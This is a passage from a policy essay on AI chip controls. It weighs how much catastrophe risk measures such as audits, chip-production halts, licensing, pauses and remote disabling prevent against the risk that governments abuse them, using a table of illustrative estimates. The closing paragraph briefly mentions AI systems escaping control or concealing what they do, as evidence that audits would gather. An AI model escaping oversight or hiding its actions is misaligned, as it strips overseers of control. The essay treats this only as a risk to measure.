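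Caplan's history also supports a lower r for captured overseers. People in totalitarian states were afraid to report bad news, and Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. An engineer in such a state might not dare to say that the leader's AI was misaligned. But these regimes were good at tasks that needed only force and resources, and closing data centres is that kind of task.

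### Chips and uranium

Advocates of strict controls often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments have monitored for decades without becoming police states. In *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, thedavidsj, a former adviser to the US government on chip exports, rejects the comparison. Large quantities of uranium are used mainly for bombs and electricity, so inspectors can monitor the uranium without monitoring everyone who uses the electricity. AI chips are general-purpose tools, so an overseer that wants to stop only dangerous uses has to look at what users are doing with them.

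The essay's author spent months looking for a mechanism that would identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there probably wasn't one. The author accepts some export controls and customer checks, but thinks severe measures probably create much greater risks than those they are meant to prevent. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* similarly argues that enforcing a pause would unacceptably raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. Neither argument includes a figure for a.

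The most direct reply to fears that oversight will be abused is the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten. It concerns Plan A, a scenario recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China jointly control AI chips and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Chip factories, large buyers and data centres would register with the government and admit inspectors. Alexander compares these rules to US controls on drugs such as Xanax, which annoy doctors and pharmacists but have not produced a dictatorship. Inspectors could leave household devices alone, because training a frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world.

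Alexander is convincing about surveillance of ordinary people but less convincing about the power to halt chips. Plan A would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre, whereas no foreign government can make a pharmacy's pills stop working. Alexander concedes that the plan would end the training of new open-weight models, and might require taxes on home computers or changes to their design if production grew quickly. He also admits that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models but drop the requirement that companies publish their research, which is meant to compensate for the ban.

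Much of the disagreement depends on what the rule forbids. Inspectors can enforce a limit on the size of a training run by counting chips and measuring power, without knowing what the model is for. To enforce a ban on dangerous purposes, they have to look at the work itself, so the uranium comparison fits a size limit fairly well but not a ban on purposes. As training becomes cheaper, a size limit will prevent less of the danger, and governments will be tempted to adopt the more intrusive ban. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives this as one reason to finish within a few decades, since stopping technical progress altogether could require measures that look authoritarian.

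The same post estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage with the remaining hidden chips. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that the parties could verify that much. They would still have to trust each other's declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment, and much of the necessary technology does not exist yet. If he is right, r is lower than the plan's supporters expect.

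### Ranking the measures

The table ranks seven measures by how many points of AI risk each prevents for every point of abuse risk it adds, with m at 10 per cent. The values of r and a are illustrative guesses, based on how directly each measure could stop a dangerous system and how much one official or government could do with it. The last three columns give the net gain in percentage points, r × m − a × d.

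| Measure | r | a (points) | Risk prevented per point of abuse | Net gain: m = 10%, d = 1 | Net gain: m = 10%, d = 2 | Net gain: m = 2%, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection | 5% | 0.05 | 10 | +0.45 | +0.40 | +0.05 |
| Location checks that cannot stop a chip | 3% | 0.05 | 6 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.01 |
| Short halts of a named system, with court review | 8% | 0.2 | 4 | +0.60 | +0.40 | −0.04 |
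| International halt to making new AI chips | 15% | 0.5 | 3 | +1.00 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| Licensing by published standards, with appeals | 12% | 0.5 | 2.4 | +0.70 | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Pause that also binds governments' own projects | 50% | 3 | 1.7 | +2.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Remote disabling controlled by one government | 10% | 2 | 0.5 | −1.00 | −3.00 | −1.80 |

A halt to chip production carries relatively little risk of abuse because it would involve monitoring a few dozen factories rather than what people do with their computers. Barnett and colleagues, who describe the idea, think rival states could easily verify the halt themselves. But existing chips would keep running, and whoever already owned the most would keep that advantage.

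Changing m and d does not alter the ranking by risk prevented per point of abuse, as long as both are the same for every measure, because every measure's ratio changes by the same proportion. But it does alter which measures are worth having and which brings the largest net gain. With m at 10 per cent and equal harms, the pause brings the largest net gain, although it ranks sixth by that ratio. If tyranny is twice as bad as the AI catastrophe, the pause does more harm than good. If m is only 2 per cent, only the audits and location checks are worthwhile. Even with equal harms, one government's remote switch is worthwhile only if m is above 20 per cent.

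Changes in a can reorder the list. If shared keys cut the abuse risk of remote disabling from 2 points to 0.4 without making disabling less effective, it would prevent 2.5 points per point of abuse and rank above licensing. If exempting security agencies from the pause lowered r to 20 per cent and raised a to 5 points, the pause would fall to the bottom.

The harm from abuse may also differ between measures. If Caplan is right, abuse of a global pause would be worse than abuse of one country's licensing law, because there might be no freer country left outside it. If d is 2 for the pause and 0.5 for licensing, the pause loses 1 point and licensing gains 0.95.

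The rows affect one another, however. A location check prevents little unless someone can act on a missing chip, and starting with the measures at the top makes it easier for a later government to adopt those at the bottom. But audits and incident reports would also help anyone who is unsure about m, because they would show how often AI systems escape control or conceal what they are doing. Governments would then have better evidence before deciding whether to take a more dangerous power.
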